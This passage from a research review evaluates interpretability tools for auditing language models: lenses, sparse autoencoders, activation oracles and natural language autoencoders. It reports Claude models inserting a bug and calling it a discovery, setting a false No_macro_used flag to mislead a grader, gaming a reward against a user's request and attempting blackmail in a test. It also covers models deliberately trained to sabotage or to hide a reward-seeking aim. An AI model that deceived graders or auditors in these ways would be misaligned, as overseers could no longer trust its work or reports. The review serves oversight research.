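There are more words in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation at all. To say that an activation contains particular words, one has to limit how many may take part. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as every point that a few of these vectors can reach with non-negative weights:

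$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w \;:\; |S| = k,\; a_w \ge 0\Big\}$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 vectors were active above chance at a typical position. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to the activation. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random vectors would explain.

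The lens gave useful readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale from 0 (the bottom of the network) to 100 (the top). Below that range the lists were mostly noise, and above it they showed the next word. A test that doesn't depend on the lens suggests the lower boundary is real. When the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries, the activations followed the proportions of the blend below layer 38 but settled sharply on one country or the other from layer 38 upwards.

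The J-space component is small, but it has most of the effect on the model's silent reasoning and on its reports of what it has in mind. In one test, the lens showed "spider" for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and swapping the spider vector for the ant vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

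The lens might have found only one of many directions that would work equally well. To check, the team built a direction for each unstated step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply that step. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the matching one in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the team also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so even the remainder worked mostly through the J-space.

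The team then suppressed the J-space altogether. At each position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and answers to open trivia questions were much worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

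### What the model uses but cannot report

A search with the lens can miss the computations behind abilities that survive suppression. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. The model had to track how many characters each line held to break its own lines in the right place. It did so correctly, but no number appeared in the lens at any position in the prompt. When the prompt asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties changed that answer to "65", but the same replacement did not move the line breaks.

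A concept can also appear in the lens without playing any role in the task. After a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

The researchers call the computations that bypass the J-space automatic, and say they can't predict which ones these will be. They warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic if training has reinforced it often enough. A lens reading can therefore miss a well-practised behaviour, and asking the model about it may activate concepts that weren't active when the model was simply carrying it out.

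### Readings from safety tests

Anthropic tried the lens on its own safety tests, including the blackmail scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 learns of an executive's affair. To see whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the team deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", at every position in layers 38 to 92. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the deletion. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 normal runs and in 13 of the 180 runs with the deletion (7%). In most of the altered runs, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

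In 71% of the normal runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so a person reading the reasoning would usually have found this out without a lens. The deletion cut that rate to 3%. Nanda objects that the deletion may have worked by stopping the model from writing certain words, since a model that has written "this is a test" is likely to act accordingly. He still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail even in the normal runs where it didn't mention a test.

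Other readings showed something that the output concealed. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received invented results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up happier news. Over those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had probably taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word about deception.

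The researchers already knew what the model had done in these cases. The cases show that lens readings can point to the right explanation, but they don't show how often the readings would point to wrongdoing in a transcript where the model did nothing wrong.

To measure evaluation awareness on a larger scale, Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to compute a score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of a hundred unrelated words. In audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUC of 0.853, though the two methods could share errors. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of tests, significantly on eight. The score separated tests from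 real use imperfectly, as only ten of 16 kinds of evaluation scored above ordinary conversations with Claude.

The score did much worse on the Qwen model trained to write § when it believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a median AUC of 0.531 with Anthropic's choice of words, which is close to chance. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, higher than the best of the ten labelled probes (0.661). The longer list reached 0.821 on real users' messages but only 0.516 on one of the two sets about evaluation awareness. A lens needs no labels, but a score computed from its output depends heavily on the choice of words.

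### Two models with planted misbehaviour

Gurnee et al. also used two models that their colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave. The first is the saboteur described at the start, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They compared four versions of it from different stages of training: a clean baseline, one fine-tuned on invented documents about cheating, one that then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and one after safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made its answer begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten words at that token.

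The lens showed almost none of these words in the baseline and many in all three later versions. The count rose when the model learned to cheat and fell somewhat after safety training. But it was already substantial after the invented documents alone, so the words may partly reflect what the model had read about rather than what it was about to do. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem in any version.

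The second model had learned to satisfy supposed biases in the system that graded it during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The team looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its answers. Both words appeared consistently, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They did not appear in a baseline model, and the logit lens did not find them in the misaligned model.

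Here too the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen "reward" and "bias" among words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Nanda was still very impressed that the lens surfaced such unexpected words, since finding this model's aim had taken many researchers a while. He was less impressed by the result on the saboteur, because he suspects its kind of misalignment is easy to detect by other means. He also cautions that such training tends to keep its narrow subject active in the model all the time, which might not happen in a naturally misaligned model.

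### What post-training adds

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, changes the lists a great deal even when nothing is wrong, so a word's absence from the base model's list doesn't show that it is unusual. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and its base model a message from a user who had taken either a normal or a dangerous dose of a painkiller. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the base model's list was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The assistant's list included "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose, even though the assistant hadn't started to reply.

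Post-training also seems to produce objections that the model doesn't voice. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes when it clearly preferred one, and wrote the other into its answer. The lens then showed "BUT" far more strongly than in the base model. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the choice it had been given. An auditor who treats every difference from the base model as suspicious would flag both reactions.

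### Reading the lists

The lens can only name a concept that is a single token. "Blackmail" is two tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried a *template lens* for longer words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the activations $\mu_w$ just before it would appear, and computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

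where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and spread of activations over all the passages. This has the same form as the directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as words got longer. But someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

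An *oracle lens* replaces the fixed vocabulary with another model, trained to propose short phrases whose directions add up to the activation. In the blackmail scenario, one of its phrases at the timestamp of an email about wiping the AI system was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The researchers think its output contains less made-up content than that of natural language autoencoders, but it also reconstructs much less of the activation.

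A list of single words doesn't show how the words relate. "Threat", "executive" and "leverage" could mean that the model is weighing a threat or that it has noticed someone else making one. Many words also appear by association. After the model read only the word "shark", its list contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Mentioning a concept anywhere in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it did. An overseer should therefore give little weight to a word that the prompt contains or strongly suggests. The researchers could make no sense of some lists, and they don't know whether those reflect noise or real content.

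An empty list is also hard to interpret, but a positive control helps. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the J-lens to look for words of disbelief while models repeated false statements. In the original model, the lens found these words well above the model's baseline, so it could detect disbelief in at least that case. In a model adapted to accept facts stated in a marked part of the prompt, the lens found no more of them for false facts than for true ones. This is some evidence that the adapted model did not disbelieve the false facts, though that model could still represent disbelief in a form that the lens misses.

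### Replication on an open model

Anthropic's models are closed, so the most useful check is Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Using a lens built from 25 passages, his team reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well, and swapping words to change its reports worked weakly. The boundaries between ranges of layers were less clear than in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

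In the two-hop test, swapping the intermediate word changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer word always worked better. We would expect this if "France" and "Paris" simply have related directions, so that swapping the first partly swaps the second. In Claude, swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation. The Qwen test doesn't rule it out, perhaps because its questions were too easy.

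Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses in an audit but much less useful for confirming them, and he expects many false positives. If the lens indicated evaluation awareness that the model hadn't stated, he would become moderately more confident that the awareness was real.

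Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which, according to a theory from neuroscience, shares a small selection of the brain's contents with many specialised processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, find close parallels in the J-space's limited capacity and its wide connections to the rest of the network. They also note that the model lacks the brain's feedback loops, and that nobody has fully shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry that the theory predicts. The comparison would matter most to an overseer if it meant that every deliberate plan must pass through the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that.

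### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool with which Tiwari and colleagues took a truth probe apart, isn't limited to words. It builds each activation from a few features, which are directions $d_i$ in a learned dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i + e$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the remainder $e$ small while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. The original method adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_i f_i$, which also shrinks the features that should be active, so newer versions such as TopK keep only the $k$ strongest. The features come without names, so a person or another language model has to label each one from the texts that activate it most. A wrong label will mislead anyone who later searches with it.

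An SAE's dictionary can list many concepts that no single word names. Gurnee and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude and measured how sharply each feature's direction picked out a few words in the J-lens. Leaving aside features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary sharply picked out a few words at any layer. The other features included one for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Most such features are useless to an overseer, but some could reflect the kind of automatic processing that the J-lens misses.

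SAEs also leave things out. No feature describes the remainder $e$, and the features can be wrong even when $e$ is small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as fairly good, but one of those three, BatchTopK, had found only three of the 3,200 features. When some features were more common than others, TopK found 43% of the features and the other kinds found 7% to 9%, always the most active ones. A dictionary learned from ordinary text could therefore easily lack a feature for something rare, such as a hidden aim that matters in one request in a million.

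A feature that matches a real direction may still have no effect on the model. In the experiments of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77% of the recovered features in a poor SAE and 9% in an excellent one had no effect, and some of these matched the true direction almost perfectly. A feature labelled "deception" therefore needs the same intervention tests as a probe. Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the search may have used the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or training text, and that no theorem shows an SAE's features to be complete.

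Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, along with many more unimportant ones. The only direct comparison of the two in an audit is small. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented at the time, such as whether it suspected it was being tested. The investigator could examine the activation at any position with the J-lens, an SAE, or a natural language autoencoder, and another model graded its conclusions. It did modestly better with the J-lens than with the SAE. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well with the J-lens as with the natural language autoencoder, even though the correct answers came from an analysis that used natural language autoencoders.

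The J-lens did clearly worse on the other two. In one of them, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The autoencoder indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian words at those early positions, and the investigator reported that there was no such representation.

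## Describing activations in sentences

The evidence that Opus 4.6 had represented its user as Russian came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in sentences. The other main kind of activation reader, the activation oracle, answers an overseer's questions about an activation. Sentences can express relations that a list of words doesn't specify, such as who is threatening whom. But both kinds of reader are language models, and can fluently describe something that isn't in the activation.

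### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target), fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on an earlier method called LatentQA, which had trained such readers only for narrow tasks. An overseer runs the target on some text and saves activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from one layer. The oracle's prompt then contains the layer's number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word?". After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each saved activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

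$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as $h_i$, so activations from any layer arrive at the same strength.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about how the assistant behaves in conversations where a system prompt gave it an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes/no questions made from seven classification datasets. The third kind needs no labels, because the oracle only has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations. Training took ten GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

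Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, a version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never writes it. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a model that follows hidden encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%, but black-box prompting scored higher than both. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is often wrong. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually answers even when its confidence is low.

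### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Training an oracle on questions requires known answers, and researchers mostly have those for facts about the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at Anthropic. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target. The *verbalizer* (AV) reads a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* (AR) sees only the description and has to produce the activation. Training minimises the squared error

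$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where every activation has been rescaled to length 1. To score an NLA, the team compares this error with $V$, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}$$

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation $\bar h$ has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output $\bar h$.

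An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input, so the team begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets that break off at a random point and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the descriptions. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. These first descriptions are Claude's guesses about another model's processing, and their style persists through the rest of training.

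Reinforcement learning then improves both parts together. For each activation in a batch, the verbalizer generates several descriptions, and each receives the reward $-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2$. Each update makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the warm start. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions by regression. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

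The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The finished NLAs showed little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

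NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. The team finds it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an overseer has to choose which ones to examine.

### Testing a description by editing it

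The reconstructor makes a simple causal test possible. The overseer changes some words in a description, reconstructs an activation from each version and steers the target with the difference:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z), \qquad h \to h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the carrot couplet, using Opus 4.6. At the newline where Haiku 3.5 had already chosen its rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and steered at that token only. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". It may also have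 worked by making the word "mouse" more likely in general, without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a reward function that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number, and the user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. According to the NLA, the model knew that even numbers earned a reward and suspected an alignment test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the last character of the reward tag. They then steered the model at that character with the average difference from five such edits. Odd answers became more common than under steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit only swapped a reward for a penalty, the model was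 probably using a representation of what the prompt rewards. However, the behaviour is fragile, since it changed with the size of the reward and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The experiment imitates a case found with the NLA in a pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a task that prohibited them, then set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader. A careful reader could have caught the false variable from the script alone, but the descriptions added a likely motive.

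### Unstated awareness of tests

The team's largest study used the NLA to measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found at least one description indicating that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. Descriptions that named a benchmark counted, but those that only identified a format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format", did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. A separate grader checked what Opus 4.6 had written for any mention of a test.

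The study covered 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The NLA measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of them, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the team ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate in such traffic could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

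Written awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail scenario, and there fewer transcripts showed awareness in the NLA's descriptions than in the text. Sampling explains part of this. If only 1% of a response's tokens reflected the suspicion, 50 random tokens would include at least one 39% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to the sentence in which the model said it was being tested, and the descriptions there showed no awareness either, so an NLA can miss a suspicion even near where the model writes it down.

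Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changes under interventions that should change the belief. They computed a steering direction from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt that didn't. On each of six evaluations, adding this direction raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, even on multiple-choice exams where the model never mentioned a test. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the audit team had subtracted the direction on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, measured awareness was almost zero to begin with, and on the other three it fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message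 from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

All three tests have weaknesses. Steering adds a "this is a test" direction to the activations that the NLA reads, so it shows that the NLA responds to that direction, but the model may represent its own suspicion differently. The rewriting changed the text as well as the model's belief, so an NLA that only recovered the text would also have responded. The comparison with real use has the same problem. Still, their results agree, and the grading rules excluded the most obvious descriptions of format.

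The percentages are not calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. Flagging a transcript for any one of 50 tokens is also an arbitrary rule, and using 100 tokens would give higher percentages. The team recommends the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. An overseer could also ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test, but the question might itself prompt that inference, and a deceptive model might lie.

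### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA helps in a full investigation. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden aim that the J-lens had picked up as "reward" and "bias". It was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases. An AI investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and use tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

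Investigators with an NLA could succeed without any access to the training data, something the team had not seen them do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on equally general data didn't help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that linked the habits to each other. However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits investigators found. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, a simple search worked so well that the NLA gave no further benefit.

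The result depended heavily on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Other NLAs read a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth the team used when it tested NLAs on ordinary Claude models. Their descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor who used only that depth would have missed the reason for the biases.

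Another reason for caution is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had been trained on the Oxford documents too. Some descriptions may have come from what it learned from those documents and not from the activation. This doesn't matter much to an auditor who wants to know what training put into the model, but it weakens the claim that the motive was active at a particular token.

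### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. The description of one text about Korean historical records cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that errors typically had the right theme but an invented detail, and that claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. They also generated a separate description for each of the last ten tokens of each text, and found that a claim at the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier tokens.

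In principle, the reconstruction error should help identify false claims, since they carry no information about the activation. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy on a single transcript to check an individual claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still judge an NLA mainly by its reconstruction score, although the objective does not force its descriptions to be faithful.

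In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into individual claims and had a judge compare these with the source text. The judge found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave a rapper's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three different wrong names. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge who saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

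Those figures overstate how many claims are false. If a model infers that its user is Russian and the NLA correctly reports this, the judge may count the claim as unsupported because the text doesn't state it. Yet overseers use NLAs to find such unstated inferences. The trend during training is harder to dismiss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as the FVE rose. A higher FVE therefore doesn't show that individual claims have become more reliable.

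### Text, activation or the reader's own knowledge

A true description can also mislead, because the reader may not have got it from the model's thinking. Activations near a sentence contain much of its wording, so a reader can recover the text and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. Oracles are especially prone to it because predicting nearby tokens is a large part of their training. A reader can also answer from its own knowledge of the world.

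Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for both. They call information *privileged* if it can be obtained from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations of readers, such as naming a country's currency. A LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the activations, and Llama itself scored the same when given only the text and the question. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the reader on most of the six sets. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a reader finds anything beyond the input.

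Next, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, which the reader had not been trained on. When the facts suited the names, such as a country that matched a surname, the reader got 72% of the countries right. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it got 3%, and when they invented the countries, foods and games too, it got nothing right. They also trained the reader, but not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful reader should have found none of these facts in the target's activations, but it gave the "correct" answer to 12% to 45% of the questions, depending on the topic.

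These tests used LatentQA readers and an older method that needs no training, and did not include NLAs. Activation oracles, which have broader training, did somewhat better on a similar test with shuffled facts. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". On open models, it named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy of the model without oracle training. On Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The oracle had not been trained on these facts, so at least some of its answers came from the activations. But the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the same people, so the oracle failed to recover most of what they had learned.

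Even a reader that uses only the activation can infer things the model did not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has detected several things about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where users come from might make that inference itself, and an overseer would then wrongly attribute it to the model.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests in which recovering nearby text could not help. The oracles had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, detect whether a user's stated preference had changed an answer without being mentioned in it, and identify what was unclear in a logic puzzle with missing information. They performed at or near chance on all three. Many of their answers were also too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, they confidently gave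 false details.

That verdict is partly too harsh. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes/no question, much as the small Qwen model in the logic task always answered YES. On a test for answers slanted to please the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but the margin between its "Yes" and "No" logits had an AUC of 0.83. Vagueness and invention remain problems in open-ended answers.

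### Oracles that learn to skip a concept

An auditor who suspects a particular model might expect an oracle trained on that model's own activations to work best. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words, trained an oracle on the activations of each, and compared these with an oracle trained on the original Qwen. For the models that gave hints and had trained on nothing else, the results were:

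| Oracle trained on | Names the exact word |
|---|---|
| the original model | 94% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% |

A linear probe could still decode the word from the oracle's late layers, so the word had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the word much more likely to appear in its answer. The oracle was also often confident in its wrong answer, so its uncertainty does not reliably indicate errors. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" still reported "moon", and vice versa.

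A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to treat the secret word as background, because the word left a trace in nearly all the activations it trained on and none of the training questions asked about it. If so, an oracle would be especially likely to miss a real hidden goal that is always active. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one small model and five words, and the effect was weaker for models that refused to talk about their secret at all. They did not test NLAs, which could have a similar problem. A reconstructor can learn to add whatever is constant across activations, so mentioning it does not increase the verbalizer's reward. The NLA for the reward-seeking model did mention the motive, even though it started as a copy of that model, so the failure is not inevitable.

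### Attempted remedies

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracle's training in four ways. They replaced the LatentQA questions with questions about what a model goes on to write in its chain of thought, and chose ones that were hard to answer from the text so far. They also trained on the target's own output, used five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. On AObench, a set of tests they designed to resist text inversion, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions made the largest difference. A combined score for avoiding made-up content rose from 69% to 85%, but the score for specific answers rose only from 0.08 to 0.21.

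Repeated sampling can make the oracle more accurate without retraining. Bauer and colleagues asked it for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded four fifths of the cases. Giving the oracle activations from more tokens also helped. When they asked why a model was about to backtrack, the oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score beat that of Qwen, which was asked the same question with the full text. But the oracles they trained on narrow tasks could only match a linear probe, never clearly exceed it. The probe remains the better choice when an overseer can state the question in advance and has labelled examples.

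For NLAs, Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the loss itself. With activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2, the same as with no description. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, "horizontal" settles the matter, and the verbalizer earns a reward.

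| Claims that the text does not support | Anthropic's release | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as the others for classifying the source text. Most of their claims still lacked support.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), the newest attempt, rewards true claims directly. A judge checked each description of a Qwen3-8B activation against the text preceding the activation and against sampled continuations. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. Using it only for the last 50 steps, after 500 without it, made claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The improved autoencoder also takes as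 input activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. The extra layers helped most with secret words that appear early in the network.

Bazzani and Mossing also provide some of the best evidence that an NLA can report more than the model itself can tell from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of essay writers, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. With nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the documents, did much better than Qwen did with either, so an overseer with a stronger model may learn more by having it read the transcript.

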